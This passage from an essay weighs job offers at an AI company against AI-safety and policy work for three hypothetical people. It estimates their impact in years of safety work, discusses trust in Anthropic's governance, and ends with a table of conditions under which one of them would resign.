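Denise's job would be to make Claude the AI that individual users prefer. Suppose her campaigns bring in $20 million a year, about three times the average employee's share. By the same method as for Hannah, that would bring AI forward by about an hour a year, and the safety field would lose six weeks of one person's work. Some of the customers she wins would otherwise have paid a rival, so the industry as a whole would gain less.

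She would get better at persuading people to try an app and keep paying for it, but she already has more than the seven years of experience the job requires. Policy work needs other skills. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Communications Manager*, for example, combines communications with government affairs to build support for laws. Selling subscriptions wouldn't help her meet legislators. If the marketing job makes her no better at policy work, and she has a 60% chance of moving after two years, the offer is worth 4.8 years minus 0.2 for the speed, compared with ten years for the policy job.

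At Anthropic she could refuse to exaggerate what Claude can do, but she would probably have much more influence on how the public understands the danger at a policy organisation. The Center for AI Safety's *Communications Lead (Research)*, a job advert that has since closed, calls public awareness the biggest bottleneck in AI safety, though an organisation hiring a communications lead has an obvious reason to think so. 80,000 Hours uses communications as its example of work whose benefit depends on how responsible the company is.

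Denise also faces the greatest risk of co-option. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study shifted their views within minutes, and she would argue for one product all day for two years. She would be less complicit than Marek, but she would still be helping to pay for work she fears when she could be doing safety work.

Her answer assumes that policy organisations lack people more than money, and it could reverse if that is wrong. The midpoints of her two salary ranges are about $180,000 apart. If she took the marketing job, lived on the policy salary and donated the difference, she could pay for about 1.3 communications managers, before tax and at $140,000 each including overheads. Over ten years that would fund 13 years of work, worth about 12 after subtracting the harm from speed. Donated shares could add more. An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith's post said the company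 matched later employees' donations one for one, on up to a quarter of their shares.

Benjamin Todd thinks communications staff are scarce, which counts against this plan, but Denise could ask the policy institute whether it would rather have her or $180,000 a year. If it prefers the money, she could first look for a better-paid job outside AI, or at another non-profit. FAR AI's advert for a *Senior Communications Manager* lists a salary of $125,000 to $175,000. She should also ask herself honestly whether she would still be giving away most of her salary in year six.

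### If all acceleration is wrong

Someone who thinks it is wrong to speed up AI at all would decline all three offers without weighing the benefits against the harms. With this view, Hannah would refuse even if a safety team promised her a transfer, because she would still consider the two years of product work wrong.

The alternatives need checking too. Hannah's medical software firm builds on existing models, so it may pay Anthropic or OpenAI each time a customer asks a question, and those fees help to buy chips. To be consistent, she might prefer a software job unrelated to AI. Marek would take the METR job, perhaps after asking which of its tests stay private, since a company can train a model to do better on a published test. Denise would look at what each policy organisation campaigns for. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants laws that protect the public "while continuing to foster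 innovation", and somebody who wants a halt may not be willing to promote that.

### If Anthropic deserves trust

Someone who trusts Anthropic counts its speed as a benefit and stays in the company job if no safety role comes up. With the figures used for Marek, and with rivals copying nothing, the three choices look like this, in years of safety work:

| Person | Alternative | Offer, if speed does harm | Offer, if Anthropic's lead does good |
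|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Marek | 10 | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| Denise | 10 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

Trust changes Marek's answer because he would add so much speed. For Hannah it produces a tie, so she could reasonably take the job for the money. Denise should still choose the policy institute, even if every customer she won came from a rival that lost as much time as Anthropic gained. Her work would then widen the lead by twice as much without speeding up the industry, but the offer would still be worth only 7.7 years.

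Trusting Anthropic mostly means trusting its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust elects a majority of the directors, but the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Employees get a special class of share with votes on a few questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and he reads the company's core business plan as AI that improves itself. A new employee would therefore have a small vote, and might be asked to use it against the trust, which is supposed to protect the mission.

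A person can also trust a company only partly. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks it has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He joined because he expected his own job to do good, which he considers a separate question from whether the company does. Someone who reasons like this could take a safety role at a company they distrust. This reasoning doesn't help Marek, because his pretraining work would do good mainly by helping the company lead.

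### Conditions for leaving that Hannah could write down

Suppose a safety manager agrees to work with Hannah one day a week, and on that basis she accepts the product job, starting on 1 February 2027. The commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* recommends committing publicly to yellow lines, at which a person seriously considers leaving, and red lines, at which they leave. Hannah could use both, and could start by settling what she may say in public. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get its approval for what he wrote about his own work there, and Anthropic agreed that he could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

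| Line | If this happens | I will |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | By 1 August 2027, no safety team uses anything I have built | Ask my manager to protect my day a week, and start applying elsewhere if the answer is no |
| Yellow | By 1 February 2028, no safety manager has told me in writing that they would interview me | Apply for five safety jobs outside the company by 1 May |
| Yellow | I spend more than $9,000 a month for three months in a row | Show my two reviewers my budget and cut it |
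| Yellow | I want to turn down a safety job somewhere else | Explain why to both reviewers before I reply |
| Red | On 1 February 2029, I have no signed transfer to a safety team that starts by 1 May | Resign that day, whatever shares are about to vest |
| Red | The company moves me to pretraining or fundraising and won't move me back within 30 days | Resign |
| Red | The company tells me to mislead users, a regulator or an outside evaluator | Refuse, get legal advice about reporting it, and resign if the company insists |
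| Red | The company closes the safety team I planned to join, and no other team will take me within 90 days | Resign |

The spending limit is roughly what she could afford on the ordinary software salary, so leaving wouldn't force her to move house. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Once the shares are listed and any waiting period for employees is over, she can sell hers as they vest, so her savings will no longer depend on the company.

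Her two reviewers are friends with no stake in an AI company. She may postpone the 2029 date once, by three months, and only if both agree. By then she will probably own more of the company, and have more friends there, than ever before. She should ask the reviewers to phone her on the morning of that date, because she may not want to call them.
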